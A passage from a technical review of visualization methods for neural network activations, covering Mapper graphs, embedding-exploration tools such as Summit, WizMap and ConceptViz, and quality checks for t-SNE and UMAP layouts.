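In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) used Mapper to study texts that people disagree about. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, to recognize offensive language. Fine-tuning rearranged the vectors into regions that match the model's predictions, even for highly ambiguous texts. Some match is expected, because a classifier's later layers have to separate texts by the answer it gives. Since ambiguous texts also fall into these regions, a clean cluster doesn't show that people would agree about the texts in it.

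### Ball mapper and SAE features

Ball mapper is a variant that uses a single radius instead of a lens and intervals. It picks some points as centres so that every point lies within that radius of at least one centre. The points within the radius of a centre form a ball. Each ball becomes a node, and an edge connects two nodes if their balls share a point.

The graph can still depend on which centres the algorithm picks. Take five points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a radius of 1. If the algorithm starts at 0 and always moves to the next uncovered point, it picks 0, 2 and 4 and draws a chain of three nodes. If it starts at 1, it picks 1 and 3 and draws only two nodes.

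*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that uses ball mapper to show SAE features. The features come from Gemma Scope, which has about 65,000 for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b. A user starts from one of two sets of concepts. The first has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. The second has 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines and was compiled with a language model's help. For each concept, the tool uses a text-embedding model to retrieve the features whose written explanations have a cosine similarity to the concept above 0.5.

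It shows the selected features side by side in a UMAP layout and a ball mapper graph. One ball mapper node contains three features related to music albums. Two of them are nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP placed them misleadingly on the plane. Another node connects food with animals by containing features for sugar, honey and bees. Features for food and for electronic devices are mixed together in the first layer but form separate groups in the last.

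The tool selects features by their explanations, so it misses relevant features whose explanations are vague or wrong. Two neighbours in the graph may have many closer neighbours that the search did not retrieve, and a path from mathematics to computer science may cross regions full of features about other subjects. The grouping of food and devices is better evidence because the explanations determine which features appear, but not how close their vectors are.

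The number of nodes in a region also depends on a limit on node size. By default, the tool repeatedly shrinks the radius by 10% until no node has more than five features, so a large, dense group breaks up into many small nodes. This limit could partly explain why the middle layers seem to have more clusters in the ball mapper graph than in the UMAP layout.

### Whether Mapper is more faithful than a flat layout

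The main argument for Mapper is that it clusters points in the original space, so the distortions of a flat layout cannot affect the clusters. Yan and colleagues compare Mapper with PCA and UMAP on the words "my", "your", "our", "her", "his" and "their" in layer 4 of their BERT model. PCA mixes the words within two groups, and UMAP splits them into five largely separate clusters. Mapper shows one connected component that branches towards a node for each word, which captures both what the words share and how they differ.

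Whether the words are connected depends on the settings, though. Yan and colleagues graphed the same vectors from the model's last layer with 20, 50 and 80 intervals, and looked at three of the meanings the model had learned to distinguish. With 20 intervals, all three were in one component. With 50, one had separated from the other two, and with 80, all three were almost completely separate. A reader who saw only one of these graphs could conclude either that the network confuses the three meanings or that it distinguishes them well.

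Edges are also sensitive to a few unusual vectors. An edge connects two clusters of 200 vectors each even if they share only one vector, and that edge can join two large components. TopoAct reduces this problem by drawing thicker edges between clusters that share a larger proportion of their vectors, and by letting users hide the weakest edges, though this adds another threshold to choose.

Alvarado, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Any Graph is a Mapper Graph*, prove that the settings can determine the result entirely. Given a dataset and a desired graph, they construct a lens, a set of overlapping regions and a clustering method that produce that graph. Graphs made with an ordinary lens aren't therefore arbitrary, because a researcher who uses vector length as the lens and equal intervals as the regions has far less freedom than the proof allows.

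The researcher still has some freedom in choosing the settings. Rathore and colleagues used 40 intervals with 20% overlap for the deer and horse branches, but 100 intervals with 40% overlap for a similar split between frogs and cats in the same layer. They acknowledge that users may adjust the settings until the graph shows what they want. Loops are particularly doubtful because earlier research showed that small ones can be artefacts. Yan and colleagues, one of whom also worked on TopoAct, left loops out of their tool for this reason. The loops in the TopoAct examples have only six nodes, so they may be artefacts.

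Brown and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, two Mapper graphs are close if their data are samples from the same distribution. Rathore and colleagues cite this stability result and a 2018 method for choosing Mapper's settings automatically. They found that the method's assumptions do not apply to activation vectors, because nobody can verify that the vectors follow the required kind of distribution or that 300,000 of them are enough. They recommend instead trying many combinations of settings and trusting structures that persist.

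Experiments give some support for the larger structures. Purvine and colleagues found similar class branches whether they used one vector per image or all of them, and the branches remained when they added slight noise to the images. Such branches also appeared in the last layers of four networks trained on ImageNet, including InceptionV1. These tests concern large groups with known labels in late layers, so they provide little assurance about a branch that starts from 381 of 300,000 vectors in the middle of a network. Testing that branch would require drawing new samples of images, rebuilding the graph with several settings and counting how often the branch reappears.

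A stable graph can also miss the shape of the data if the lens is unsuitable. When the lens is the distance from the centre, every new sample from the circle in the earlier example gives a chain of three nodes instead of a loop.

To draw the graph on a flat screen, most of these tools use a force-directed layout, which pulls connected nodes together and pushes the others apart. Two components can end up next to each other just because there was space. The tools of Yan and colleagues can instead place each node at the average position of its vectors in a layout such as UMAP. This makes the graph easier to compare with other maps but brings back that layout's distortions. The edges are the same in either case. Readers of a Mapper graph should therefore rely on the connections and ignore the distances, which is not possible on a UMAP layout of separate points.

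## Interactive tools for exploring representations

Interactive tools let a reader zoom in on one region of a crowded map, look up the inputs behind a point, and compare layers. Some also let the reader change an activation and see how the output changes. Many of these tools work on any embeddings, which are vectors that represent items such as words or images and include activation vectors.

### Looking up neighbours and choosing axes

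Before building the tool described in *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) informally interviewed engineers and researchers at Google. The interviewees repeatedly said they wanted to check a point's nearest neighbours, see large clusters and the overall shape of the data, and find directions that have a meaning.

Clicking on a point in the Embedding Projector lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. The tool computes these from the original vectors, so the list is correct even where the layout is distorted. A user can also select a group of points and run PCA or t-SNE on that group alone.

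To look for a meaningful direction, the user types two search terms. The tool averages the vectors of the items that match each term and uses the difference between the averages as an axis:

position of x = x · (average of group A − average of group B)

Smilkov and colleagues tried this on short phrases from emails and found a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases that end in full stops and those that end in exclamation marks. Some separation along such an axis is expected because the tool builds the axis from the two groups. Even two random groups would separate with hundreds of dimensions and only a few dozen phrases. Plotting phrases left out of the averages would be a fairer check.

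### Zooming from an overview to single points

*WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) puts density contours, automatic labels and individual points on one map. To make the contours, the tool places a small bell-shaped hill over each point, adds up the hills on a 200 by 200 grid and draws lines of equal height, like those on a hiking map. It includes labels and points because users in an earlier study, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that contours alone restricted their view of local structure.

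The contours show the density of points on the plane. Because UMAP gives each point its own distance scale, the original vectors are not necessarily tightly packed where the contours peak.

To write the labels, WizMap divides the plane into four squares, each of these into four smaller squares, and so on. It then scores the words in each square with a version of TF-IDF, a standard measure in text search:

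score = (word's share of the text in the square) × log(number of squares / number of squares with the word)

Suppose there are 64 squares. If "translation" makes up 2% of the words in one square and occurs in four squares altogether, it scores 0.02 × ln 16 ≈ 0.055. If "model" makes up 3% but occurs in every square, it scores 0. As the user zooms in, labels from smaller squares replace those from larger ones. For items other than text, the tool shows the examples nearest the centre of the square's points. Labelling 1.8 million texts at three zoom levels took about 55 seconds on a laptop. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are sensitive to the size of the squares, just as an activation atlas is sensitive to the choice of grid.

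*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025), a tool from Apple, links the map to charts and a table of the user's other data about each item. In the paper's example of 196,630 wine reviews, filtering by three countries leaves 140,732 highlighted on the map and updates every chart. Someone studying an image classifier could filter the same way for photographs it misclassifies. On a laptop, the tool draws 4 million points at 60 frames per second and more than 10 million at 25.

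Embedding Atlas also automatically finds and labels clusters based on the density of points on the plane. If UMAP has split one group of vectors in two, the tool will give each half its own label, which can make the split look more meaningful than it is.

### Choosing landmarks with random walks

Another way to make room on the screen is to show only some of the points at first. Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021), in *HUMAP*, describe the hierarchical version of UMAP behind Concept Explorer, the tool that Marcílio-Jr and Eler used for their map of SmolLM2 feature explanations. HUMAP picks representative points, called landmarks, as follows:

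1. It builds UMAP's weighted graph of nearest neighbours and divides each point's weights by their total. Weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.14 become probabilities of 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09.
2. From every point, it takes ten random walks of ten steps each, choosing every step with these probabilities.
3. It keeps the points where the most walks end. The user decides how many to keep.
4. It starts more random walks from the remaining points. A point joins the neighbourhood of each landmark that its walks reach.
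5. It compares landmarks by the points their neighbourhoods share, and lays them out with UMAP.

Repeating the steps on the landmarks gives a coarser level. The similarity in step 5 is

similarity of two landmarks = points in both neighbourhoods / size of the largest neighbourhood on that level

If two landmarks share 20 points and the largest neighbourhood has 100, their similarity is 0.2. Two landmarks with identical neighbourhoods of ten points would get only 0.1. UMAP partly offsets this by subtracting each point's distance to its nearest neighbour.

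When a user selects some landmarks, the tool lays out the points they represent. The landmarks start from their positions on the level above and move only a small fraction of the usual amount (Marcílio-Jr and colleagues recommend 0.01), so the new map resembles the part of the old one that the user selected. In Concept Explorer, one landmark for symbols and markers expands into 20 features, including some for programming tokens, placeholders, Java annotations and list separators.

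Marcílio-Jr and Eler also want users to find the rarest concepts, but their method is unlikely to show isolated features on the top level. Few other features have an isolated feature as a neighbour, so few random walks end there and it is unlikely to become a landmark. Concept Explorer draws each landmark with a circle whose area reflects how many features it represents, and presents small circles as candidates for rare concepts. But a small circle only means that few explanations are similar. A feature for full stops would be active often, yet it could have a small circle if it were the only such feature in the dictionary. Counting how often each feature is active would measure rarity directly.

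### Following concepts through the layers

The maps described so far show one layer at a time. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) draws a graph of how InceptionV1 builds up its representation of a class across nine layers. Each node is a channel, which is the same neuron repeated at every position, and each edge joins two channels in neighbouring layers.

To find which channels matter for a class, Summit takes each channel's highest activation in each image of the class. For each image, it ranks a layer's channels by this value and keeps the top ones until they account for 3% of the layer's total. A channel's score is the number of images in which it is kept. To score the edges between channels, Summit isolates the part of a channel's input that comes from one channel in the previous layer and takes its highest value. For each receiving channel and each image, it records the five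 previous-layer channels that contribute most, then counts the images in which each edge is recorded.

The full graph has hundreds of thousands of edges, so Summit reduces it with personalized PageRank, a variant of the method Google developed to rank web pages. It models a random walk that is more likely to follow edges with larger weights and occasionally jumps back to a channel with a high activation score. Summit keeps the channels the walk visits most.

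The graph for "tench", a fish, contains many detectors for fingers, hands and people in its early layers, and none for fish until mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most of them show a person holding the fish. For comparison, they chose the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph contains no detectors for people.

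Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people to recognize a tench. The graph makes this plausible, but the counts show only which channels respond strongly and what feeds into them. If most photographs of a tench include hands, hand detectors will score highly whether or not they raise the "tench" logit. Summit clearly had this problem with five channels in mixed3a and mixed3b, including one that responds to the frame of the image. They were highly active for every class, and the researchers had to remove them and recompute all the graphs. Covering the hands in photographs of tench and measuring the change in the logit would test the conclusion.

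Several channels in a layer often detect nearly the same thing, which clutters such a graph. Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, group them in two stages. In the first, they compare the 200 images that activate each neuron most. Hashing, a way of sorting similar items into the same bucket, avoids the need to compare every pair. If two neurons' lists have a Jaccard similarity of s, the probability that they share at least one bucket is

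1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

Two neurons that share 36 of their 200 images have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.1 and an 86% chance of landing in the same group. If they share only 19, the chance is 22%. This stage may group neurons for cars with neurons for roads, since cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The second stage separates them by checking whether the neurons respond at the same places in an image. This check is fairly loose, because a match in a single image is enough to group two neurons.

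NeuroCartography also has a map of all the neurons. Park and colleagues train a vector for each neuron so that neurons get similar vectors if they share some of the images that activate them most strongly, then lay out the vectors with UMAP. Neurons for dog faces and dog tails are therefore neighbours on the map, even though they detect different things.

Users can also switch on a group of neurons and see which groups respond in later layers, which Park and colleagues call a concept cascade. The tool sets the group's activations to 1 at every position, with no input image, and computes the following layers. Because this is an intervention, it provides more evidence about the network's connections than Summit's counts do. But no photograph has a dog face at every position and nothing else, so the network may behave differently on real images.

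### Comparing layers and stages of training

Separate UMAP layouts of a network at different stages of its training do not line up, since each may come out turned or mirrored. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroMapper*, use a variant called AlignedUMAP, which computes the layouts for all the stages together. In outline, it minimizes

(sum of the UMAP losses of all stages) + λ Σₜ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ(t) − yᵢ(t+1)‖²

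where yᵢ(t) is the position of photograph i at stage t. The second term penalizes movement between one stage and the next. If λ is too small, the maps can still turn and flip. If it is too large, a photograph may stay in place on the map although its activation vector has changed a lot.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and two versions of ResNet-50. In a late block of the well-trained version, each class formed a clear cluster. In the overfitted version, which had learned its training examples too closely, the clusters broke up further. They suggest that an overfitted network may draw too many distinctions within a class. However, UMAP can break up a continuous cloud by itself, and the study compared only one pair of networks. Measuring the spread within classes in the original space, for several networks of each kind, would show whether the pattern is real.

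Summit also shows how classes move between layers. It aligns the maps more simply, by starting each layer's UMAP from the previous layer's layout. The class "horsecart" begins near machines such as harvesters and snowploughs, moves towards animals such as bison and oxen in the middle layers, and returns to the machines at the end. Summit ranks classes by cosine similarity without using the layout, so a user can check whether the neighbours in the ranking change in the same way.

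The grand tour, which Li, Zhao and Scheidegger applied to neural networks in 2020, avoids the alignment problem by using only linear projections. It shows each activation vector x at

y = P(t) x

where P(t) has two perpendicular rows of length 1 that turn smoothly, so that the viewer sees the data from one angle after another. If the tool uses the same P for two stages of training, a point moves only if its activation vector has changed. The drawback is that any one view shows little of a wide layer. A random view contains on average 2/n of the squared distance between two points in n dimensions, which is 20% for ten class scores but only 0.4% for a layer with 512 neurons. The method also can't use the same P for two layers of different widths.

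*Embedding Comparator* (2019) scores how similar each item's representation is in two embeddings and uses the scores to direct users to the items that differ, so it does not depend on matching positions. It uses PCA for the layout by default, partly because PCA gives the same result every time, which people had asked for in interviews.

### From a concept to an intervention

Someone who already has a concept in mind needs to find the right feature before testing it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built a tool that covers the whole process for Gemma-2-2b, with a dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer:

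1. The user types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording.
2. A text-embedding model compares the wording with the written explanations of all the features. The tool then counts how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches come from each dictionary, ranks the dictionaries on each count and averages the three ranks.
3. The user picks a dictionary and sees its features in a UMAP layout of their explanations, with the matches highlighted and a pin for the concept.
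4. For a chosen feature, the tool plots text passages by how strongly they activate it and how well they fit its explanation.
5. The user enters new text and sees the feature's activation on each token.
6. The user steers the model by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction d to the activations, x + s·d, and compares the outputs for several values of s.

A dictionary that ranks 2nd, 1st and 1st on the three counts has an average rank of 1.33, which places it above one that ranks 1st, 3rd and 2nd, with an average of 2. Feature splitting can affect this ranking, because a dictionary with 30 near-copies of one plant feature will have more matches than a dictionary with a single good one.

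Step 4 is the most useful check, because it tests for errors in the explanation that the earlier steps rely on. In one example, an expert searched for "plant" and found a feature in layer 4 with the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage activated the feature strongly but fitted the explanation badly, because the plant in it was a factory. The feature evidently responds to the word "plant" and not only to vegetation. The expert then confirmed this with new text.

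The steering test in the same example is weaker. The prompt was about walking into a beautiful garden, and the model wrote more about plants when the feature was turned up and more about the surroundings and feelings when it was turned down. But a prompt about a garden already makes plants a likely topic, and the example doesn't compare the feature with other directions. That comparison is needed because Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with partly random directions edited facts about as well as trained ones. The test would be more convincing if it also added random directions of the same length and used a prompt unrelated to gardens.

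### How researchers have evaluated the tools

Most of the evidence for these tools consists of examples chosen by the people who built them:

| Tool | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Embedding Projector | Informal interviews before the design |
| WizMap | Two invented users exploring real data; computing time |
| Embedding Atlas | Comparison of features with five other tools by two of its developers; drawing speed |
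| HUMAP | Running time and layout quality on four datasets |
| Concept Explorer | One worked example |
| Summit | Worked examples |
| NeuroCartography | People's judgements of neuron groups; worked examples |
| NeuroMapper | One worked example |
| ConceptViz | Two worked examples by experts; a study with 12 students |

SAE Semantic Explorer, the ball mapper tool, also comes with a few representative cases and no user study. The tests of speed and layout quality measure the software, not what people learn from it. HUMAP's results were mixed. HSNE, an older hierarchical method, preserved many more neighbours on a dataset of developing cells, while HUMAP did considerably better at the top levels of a map of handwritten digits once Marcílio-Jr and colleagues gave more weight to local neighbours.

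Park and colleagues report that, in a large evaluation, people found NeuroCartography's groups of neurons coherent and agreed on what they meant. This supports the grouping method but does not show whether users of the tool reach correct conclusions about InceptionV1, since a group can look coherent and still have little influence on the network's output.

The ConceptViz study comes closest to testing a tool in use. The 12 participants were computer science students who had taken part in research on language models, and three had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated ten statements from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for "It is easy to learn the system" to 4.67 for the workflow and for wanting to use the system again.

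These high ratings measure satisfaction. Li and colleagues do not report how many participants found a suitable feature for negative emotions, how long they took or how they would have done with another tool. The researchers had also just demonstrated their own system to the participants, which tends to make people rate more generously. The participants' comments are more informative than their scores. One said that the layout did not always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything meaningful. A user who keeps trying until the output fits the concept may become confident in a feature that has little to do with that concept.

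Casper and colleagues asked people to pick the true trigger of a planted fault from eight options, which shows that researchers can score such judgements. Researchers could test ConceptViz by giving half the participants the full tool and the other half a searchable list of the same features and explanations. Each participant would study a feature and then predict which of 20 new passages activate it. The model's actual activations would give the right answers, so the scoring would not depend on anyone's opinion about what the feature means.

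## Checking whether a pattern on a map is in the data

A researcher can compare the layout with the original vectors before relying on an island, gap or path on a map. The usual check is a score for the whole layout. Newer checks involve examining individual points or repeating the layout on slightly altered data.

### Four scores for a layout

Neighbourhood preservation is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its k nearest on the plane:

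NP = (1 / nk) Σᵢ |Oᵢ ∩ Pᵢ|

Here n is the number of points, Oᵢ is the set of i's k nearest neighbours in the original space, and Pᵢ is the same set on the plane. This score treats a near miss and a gross error alike. Trustworthiness and continuity take the size of each error into account. Trustworthiness penalizes false neighbours, which are in Pᵢ but not in Oᵢ:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

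The inner sum runs over i's false neighbours, and r(i, j) is j's rank when all points are ordered by their original distance from i. Continuity uses the same formula for lost neighbours, which are in Oᵢ but not in Pᵢ, and ranks j by its distance from i on the plane.

Suppose that six points lie along a line and the layout also puts them on a line, but moves C to the far side of the other group:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
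|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Position in the layout | 0 | 1 | 17 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

With two neighbours each, D, E and F keep both, A and B keep one, and C keeps neither. Neighbourhood preservation is 8/12, or 0.67. The penalties are:

| Point | False neighbours (original place) | Penalty | Lost neighbours (place in the layout) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
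| A | D (3rd) | 1 | C (5th) | 3 |
| B | D (3rd) | 1 | C (5th) | 3 |
| C | E (4th), F (5th) | 5 | B (4th), A (5th) | 5 |
| D, E, F | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | | 11 |

The factor in front of the sum is 2/60, so trustworthiness is 1 − 7/30 = 0.77 and continuity is 1 − 11/30 = 0.63. Continuity is lower because the map puts C, a neighbour of A and B in the data, at the far end of the line, while D, which replaces C as their neighbour on the map, was already the next nearest point in the data.

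The rank correlation of distances covers the large-scale arrangement. It ranks all m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points by distance, once in each space, and compares the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, assuming no ties. The result is 1 if both spaces put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

On large datasets, a layout can get a high trustworthiness score even when it gives points the wrong neighbours. A random layout scores about 0.5. With 5,000 points and seven neighbours per point, a layout could replace all of each point's true neighbours with points that were originally around 100th nearest and still score 0.98.

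### Bad layouts with good scores

In *Necessary but not Sufficient*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) deliberately made misleading layouts that scored well. They trained one neural network to predict a quality measure for each point, and a second to place the points where the first predicted high values. They ran 480 experiments and calculated 17 measures for each, using six datasets, four layout methods, four neighbourhood sizes and five choices of which measures to target.

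In many cases the points collapsed towards the edges of the plot while the targeted score hardly changed or even rose. For handwritten digits laid out with Isomap, an older method, trustworthiness rose from 0.76 to 0.91. After a few steps of smoothing, some of the digit layouts looked like a dumbbell or a ring, shapes that the data do not have. In a talk, *What is a good projection* (2025), Telea compares a t-SNE layout of phone motion data with an altered version. Trustworthiness fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 and continuity from 0.99 to 0.97. But the Jaccard similarity between neighbours in the data and neighbours in the layout fell from 0.37 to 0.13, which means the altered version kept about 23% of neighbours instead of 54%.

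Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a layout, but a high score is not enough to accept one. The altered Isomap layout really did keep more true neighbours, 29% compared with 15%, but a neighbour score doesn't measure the shapes that people notice on a map.

Raising the neighbour-based scores tended to lower the distance-based ones, so Machado and colleagues recommend using eight measures together that mostly vary independently. No single one of the eight detected every bad layout. Machado and colleagues think it unlikely, though possible, that an ordinary layout algorithm would accidentally produce a bad layout that scores well.

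### Points with an arbitrary or incomplete position

A score for the whole layout doesn't show which points are unreliable. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, freeze a finished layout, add one new vector and compute where it would land. As the vector moves smoothly through the original space, its position on the map should also change smoothly. In a test with two overlapping clouds, they moved the vector in a straight line from one centre to the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. The map therefore places a vector near the middle clearly in one cluster, even though it could belong to either cloud.

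The perturbation score measures how far a point moves on the map when its vector shifts a fixed distance along one of the data's three main directions of variation. The singularity score uses an infinitely small shift instead, and detects the small false fragments that appear when t-SNE's perplexity is too low.

Liu and colleagues tested the perturbation score on a map of an image classifier's activations. They trained the classifier on ten kinds of object but also included photographs of textures in the map. t-SNE placed some textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. In these clusters, the score separated textures from ordinary photographs with an average AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 and 0.41 for two standard methods of finding unusual data. The score is useful as a warning, but it would miss many misplaced points.

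The method assumes that one point barely affects the rest of the layout. In tests with 1,000 to 5,000 points, adding a point changed the layout by about 3% to 7%. But the run with the added point started from the first layout, so these tests do not measure how much layouts differ between random starts. The assumption can fail. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the mean of their data, two clusters disappeared. Even with shortcuts, computing the score takes about half a second per point on a laptop, or more than five days for a million activation vectors, so an atlas maker would have to check a sample.

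Some vectors have no single correct position on a map. The word "jaguar" belongs with both cats and cars, and the patch showing a wet dog belongs with both dogs and lakes. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich give such points several positions in *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026). They take UMAP's graph of neighbours, remove redundant edges, and look for points whose removal would split the graph around them into separate pieces. They then give each of these points one copy per piece before UMAP draws the layout.

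In one map of a network that reads house numbers, a photograph of a 1 that the network misread as a 7 normally appears only among the sevens. After its point is split, a copy also appears among the ones, which makes the mistake easier to understand. The method finds such points in the graph, before the layout can distort anything, but the user sets how many edges to remove and how large an area counts as the surroundings.

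*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), by the same three researchers, deals with clusters that someone expected but cannot find. It also uses the graph, and scores each point i for precision and recall:

precision = (total weight of edges to points with i's label) / (total weight of all i's edges)

recall = share of the other points with i's label that have an edge to i

If a dog patch has edges of weight 1 and 0.41 to other dogs and 0.17 to a wolf, its precision is 1.41 / 1.58 = 0.89. Considering more neighbours tends to raise recall and lower precision. If the graph does not connect points with the same label, the layout has no basis for grouping them, and the problem is in the data, the labels or the number of neighbours. If the graph connects them well but no cluster appears on the map, the problem is in the layout.

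The weights may matter less than the formula implies, since Damrich and Hamprecht found that inverting UMAP's weights had little effect on the layout. The method also needs labels, so it can help explain why an expected cluster is missing but cannot test whether an unexpected island is in the data.

### Repeating the layout

A simple precaution is to run the layout several times. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On some datasets the runs were nearly identical, while on others even the number of visible clusters changed. The researchers suggest aligning the runs and giving each point its median position, to prevent people from choosing the run they like best. These median layouts scored about as well as single runs on most quality measures.

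However, a layout can be stable across runs and still fit noise. When Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP 1,000 times on points from a three-dimensional bell-shaped cloud, which has no clusters, the median layout was almost the same as a single run. Both showed dense and sparse areas that the cloud does not have. A likely reason is that changing the random seed leaves the sample and its nearest-neighbour graph unchanged, so every run fits the same random variation in the sample. Someone who tried ten seeds and got the same picture could easily mistake those areas for real structure.

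The remedy is to change the data as well, by adding noise or leaving out some points before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false structure without much effect on the quality scores. Stronger noise damaged local detail but often improved the scores for large-scale structure. The maker of an activation atlas can do better by running new photographs through the network and checking whether the pattern reappears.

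In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) compared three ways of changing the data: resampling it, adding noise, and duplicating some of the most unusual points. They tracked the quality scores as each change got stronger. On five datasets, they tested PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which is designed to preserve all distances.

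t-SNE generally had better trustworthiness and continuity than UMAP but could still be fragile. In data on blood cells, adding duplicates of unusual cells equal to 2% of the dataset visibly rearranged a mixed cluster. In data on developing worm neurons, duplicates equal to 1% were enough to hide all but one of the developmental paths that PCA had shown. A photo collection with many copies of a few odd images might distort an atlas in the same way.

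With MDS, by contrast, duplicating unusual neurons raised the scores and made more of the paths visible. On the unaltered data, MDS scored better than PCA overall, but several of the paths were easier to see with PCA. Hasan and colleagues therefore set no general threshold for an acceptable change and advise users to check the particular structure they want to interpret.

### Confirming the known and then reading the unknown

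Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, studied how scientists use these layouts. They analysed citations in 21,249 papers from outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, and closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Researchers often confirmed that a layout showed what they expected, took this as validation of the data and the method, and then used the layout to find new hypotheses. As with the single-cell maps, finding the expected pattern gives little support to the new hypotheses, since a layout can show known groups correctly and still contain false ones. Misreadings were common, especially when researchers interpreted the layout by eye.

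*Embryology of a Language Model* takes a similar approach. Wang and colleagues mapped tokens by how 16 attention heads affect the prediction of each token. They first looked at induction, the completion of a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text. Previous work had found the heads responsible, and the map grew thicker as these heads developed. The researchers then turned to the next most obvious change, a group of spaces and line breaks that sticks out from the main body of the map. They call it the "spacing fin" and suggest that the model has learned to count spaces.

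Wang and colleagues argue that these patterns are real because they are large and depend on which points are close together in both the original space and the layout. They redrew the map with UMAP's number of neighbours ranging from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any pattern that did not appear every time. Three more models, trained from different random starts, also developed a fin, although not always in the same way.

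Wang and colleagues have evidence for induction that doesn't depend on UMAP. Between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Their evidence for the fin is less complete. The fin is not visible in the first three principal components, which account for 98.4% of the variance. They infer that the other 13 directions separate it and that UMAP preserves this information, but UMAP can also make a slight difference conspicuous. The best evidence for the fin is that the average of the original 16 numbers changes with the number of preceding spaces. This supports the idea that the model treats long runs of spaces differently, but an average cannot show that the tokens form a distinct structure.

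Researchers could also test whether all 16 numbers predict the number of preceding spaces better than the first three components alone, using documents left out of the fitting. They could then replace the spacing tokens' values in the other 13 directions with Gaussian noise of the same variance and redraw the map. If a fin still appeared, its shape would not be evidence of structure in those directions. To test whether the model uses such a structure, they could switch off the heads most closely associated with it. If the model does use it, predictions should worsen more after long runs of spaces than after single spaces.

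### A check for each kind of claim

A researcher who has noticed a pattern can test it in five steps:

1. State the claim precisely, and set aside new data to test it.
2. Return to the original vectors and measure the claimed relation there.
3. Repeat the layout with other settings and seeds, then with new or altered data.
4. Apply the same analysis to data without the claimed structure. Shuffling each neuron's values among the inputs keeps the range of every neuron but destroys the combinations.
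5. Change the activations or the input and see whether the model responds as the claim predicts.

The measurement, the comparison and the intervention depend on the claim:

| Claim | Measurement in the original space | Comparison | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs are neighbours | Look up each one's nearest neighbours | Random pairs from the same layer | Swap their activation vectors and see whether the output stays similar |
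| Some inputs form a cluster | Cluster a new sample and see whether the group returns | Shuffled data, and one smooth cloud with the same covariance | Remove the direction that distinguishes the group and compare the effect on members and non-members |
| A gap separates two groups | Count the vectors that lie between the groups' centres | One smooth cloud with the same covariance | Move activations across the gap in small steps and look for a sudden change in the output |
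| A quantity changes along a path | Measure the quantity and the distance between successive vectors | Other curves drawn on the same map | Move activations along the path in the original space |
| An input is an outlier | Measure the distance to its nearest neighbours | The same distance for ordinary new inputs | Alter the unusual part of the input and see whether its vector moves closer to the others |

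A smooth cloud of points with the same covariance as the real data is a stricter comparison than shuffled data for clusters and gaps, because it keeps the correlations between neurons but has no separate groups. Shuffling removes all those correlations, so almost any real layer will look more structured than its shuffled version. A researcher can test for a gap by finding the centres of the two groups in one half of the data and counting the vectors between them in the other half.

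Not every claim needs all five steps. Looking up two patches in the original space is enough to tell whether they are neighbours, without redrawing the map. A search for outliers should also start in the original space, since both t-SNE and UMAP tend to hide outliers. A claim that the network uses a pattern always needs the last step, an intervention, as when Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a whale. The intervention needs its own control, such as an unrelated patch of the same size or a random direction of the same length.
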